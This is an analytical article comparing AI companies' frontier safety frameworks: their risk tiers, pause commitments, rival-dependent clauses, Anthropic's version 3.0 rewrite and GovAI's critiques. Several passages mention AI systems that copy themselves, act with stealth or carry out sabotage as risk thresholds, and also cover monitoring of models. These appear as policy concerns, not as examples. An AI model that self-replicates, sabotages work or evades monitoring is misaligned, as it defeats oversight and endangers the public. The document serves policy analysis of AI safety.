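A "yes" in the table can mean different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both use the labels High and Critical for weapons, but they define Critical differently. If a model gives meaningful help to someone with a science degree who wants to make a known weapon, it is High at both companies. If it makes this much easier for someone with little skill, Microsoft calls it Critical. OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats and for models that can make a biological agent without human intervention.

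In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member criticizes Google for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, which is all that separates its two tiers for CBRN weapons. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still put it in different tiers.

Even within one company, the same rating can carry different requirements for different risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for biology requires security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. Cyber is the only category in which a High rating also requires safeguards against misalignment.

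The developers' entries vary most in the column for autonomy or misalignment. Magic is concerned about a model that copies itself and adapts, while Microsoft puts AI research under advanced autonomy. Google used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain but merged it with AI research in April 2026. The review of Google's framework calls the resulting threshold for stealth "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests Google would use to apply it.

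Anthropic's own plan for misaligned systems mainly commits it to publishing descriptions of its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding. Companies should make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. The argument can be simple at first, because a company can point to things its models cannot yet do.

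### When companies say they will stop

METR found that nine of the twelve companies had stated conditions for holding back a release and eight for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver mentioned only release, Magic and NVIDIA mentioned only development, and Cohere mentioned neither.

These statements vary in strength. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Amazon says its developers will apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI has a clear rule about halting at Critical, but its 2025 framework did not say what safeguards would let work resume. OpenAI had to work out much of this for cyber in August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical.

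In all these cases the company judges whether its own model has met the condition, and it can also change the condition. Anthropic did so in February 2026, in the largest revision any of the three leading companies has made to its promises.

### Anthropic's split between plans and recommendations

Before version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language when it separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

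Anthropic's explanation was partly that the evidence was inconclusive. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most of the quick tests for biological risk but the company could not show that they were dangerous. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought that some of the strongest protections were beyond what any company could provide alone.

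Another problem, as GovAI explains, was that a company required to pause or buy very expensive protection when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to admit that it has reached one. Removing that requirement makes it easier for the company to be honest. Anthropic's announcement about its AI research threshold in November 2026 fits this reasoning.

Anthropic's old policy already allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version required only that a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

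GovAI notes that Anthropic reversed its starting point. Its old policy began with strong future protections and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors did less. The new policy begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies might produce the same result when developers know what their competitors are doing. But the evidence about competitors is usually unclear, and Anthropic is then more likely to proceed with weaker protections under the new policy than under the old one.

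Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. The old policy required a detailed argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a much higher one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic's new risk reports also cover misalignment.

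Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals instead of binding promises, and says it will openly grade its progress. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were fairly easy, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the roadmap will work for more demanding goals.

The best argument for binding rules is that Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers it deployed with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hopes that public goals will have the same effect, but a company that misses a goal faces some embarrassment rather than the product delay that was supposed to follow a missed requirement.

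### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies allow for what their competitors do, though with different effects:

| | If this happens | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| Google | Other public models have similar abilities | It may take this into account when judging the remaining risk |
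| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk |
| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | It will delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

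The clauses at OpenAI and Google can only loosen a company's protections, while Anthropic's can only tighten them. For example, if three companies' protections rated 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, a rule like OpenAI's would let the company at 9 drop to just above 3, as long as overall risk did not meaningfully rise. Under Anthropic's last clause, the company at 7 would try to reach 9.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation. If several companies have similar models and even one of them lacks a strong safety argument, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In the summer of 2026, it stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, though no clause required it to. That is some evidence that a company may act without a rule, although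 pausing for a few weeks is a much smaller setback than falling a generation behind.

Arguments about rivals have a deeper weakness. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the risk, because people could use the other four. All five models then stay on the market, and no company is responsible for the combined risk.

Anthropic has added some protection against this. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also describe how its protections compare with those of competitors and what it has done to promote regulation. These requirements make it harder for executives to use the excuse without scrutiny, but they won't reduce the combined risk by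 themselves.

### GovAI's verdict and the critics

GovAI's reviewers disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. Of the three options they saw, they preferred that Anthropic drop its promise to pause, explain why and publish more. Anthropic could instead keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier, or keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.

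GovAI still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause faces public anger and perhaps government action, but it would probably face less of both if it published a report admitting high risk and then released the model anyway. GovAI worried about this less than some other critics because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

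Other critics lost trust in Anthropic. According to GovAI, many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some critics also argue that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Whichever side is right, readers misunderstood the promise for more than two years, so they could not learn much from it about what Anthropic would do.

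GovAI also suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. This is a strong criticism, because competition could explain why a company might refuse a long pause but not why it would refuse to guarantee a team's budget.

Anthropic's later revisions have both strengthened and weakened its accountability. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted reports from all regularly cleared staff to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

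Google's framework gets a milder review from a GovAI staff member, who praises the new lower tiers and the stronger security, and tentatively welcomes the fact that Google hasn't written a second framework for legal purposes. But Google says only that it may involve outside parties "as needed", and does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. A company can therefore cover every domain in the table and still give outsiders few ways to check its decisions.

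### Seizure of power by insiders

None of the twelve companies has a separate category for people inside an AI company using its models to take power. Someone who wants to seize control of a government or an economy normally needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. With a model that can do the work of thousands of skilled employees, that person would need far fewer helpers. Executives and senior engineers would be best placed to use such a model this way, since they can access versions without the restrictions applied to the public ones.

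Anthropic comes closest to covering this. At its threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says the controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Its own plan at that threshold includes using AI to search development records for worrying behavior by employees.

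Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. This is a problem for enforcement if the chief executive is the source of the danger, because the chief executive would then help approve the report on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the report and could object, but ordinarily only after the decision.

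OpenAI discussed concentration of power in November 2026 without making it a risk domain. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue that commercial competition helps prevent it. That is partly right, because a company is less able to dominate others that have equally good models. The argument is less reassuring for AI that can automate AI research, the ability most likely to let one company get far ahead of the others. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a faction within one of them.

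The frameworks omit insider misuse partly because they rely on testing, and a test can't show who will control a model or what those people want. The risk of insider misuse depends on access rules, records and the board's independence. Frameworks could make these standing requirements, as they do with weight security.

### How long a list should be

The omission of persuasion has drawn more criticism than any other. Mowshowitz considered its inclusion one of the best features of OpenAI's first framework because other companies had left it out. He wanted them to add it, but most still haven't.

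Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their lists short. Each domain needs specialists, tests and safeguards, and listing one without them adds no protection. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

Anthropic's early experience with testing supports this. Its first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Adding more domains could have a similar effect if the staff stayed the same size.

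The argument is much stronger for dangers that would stop a release than for dangers a company only studies. A rule that can halt a product needs a clear threshold and good evidence, and few dangers allow for both. Studying a danger takes less effort, and it is how a company finds out whether a threshold is possible. OpenAI's Research Categories follow this approach, but the five listed in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* do not include misuse by insiders.
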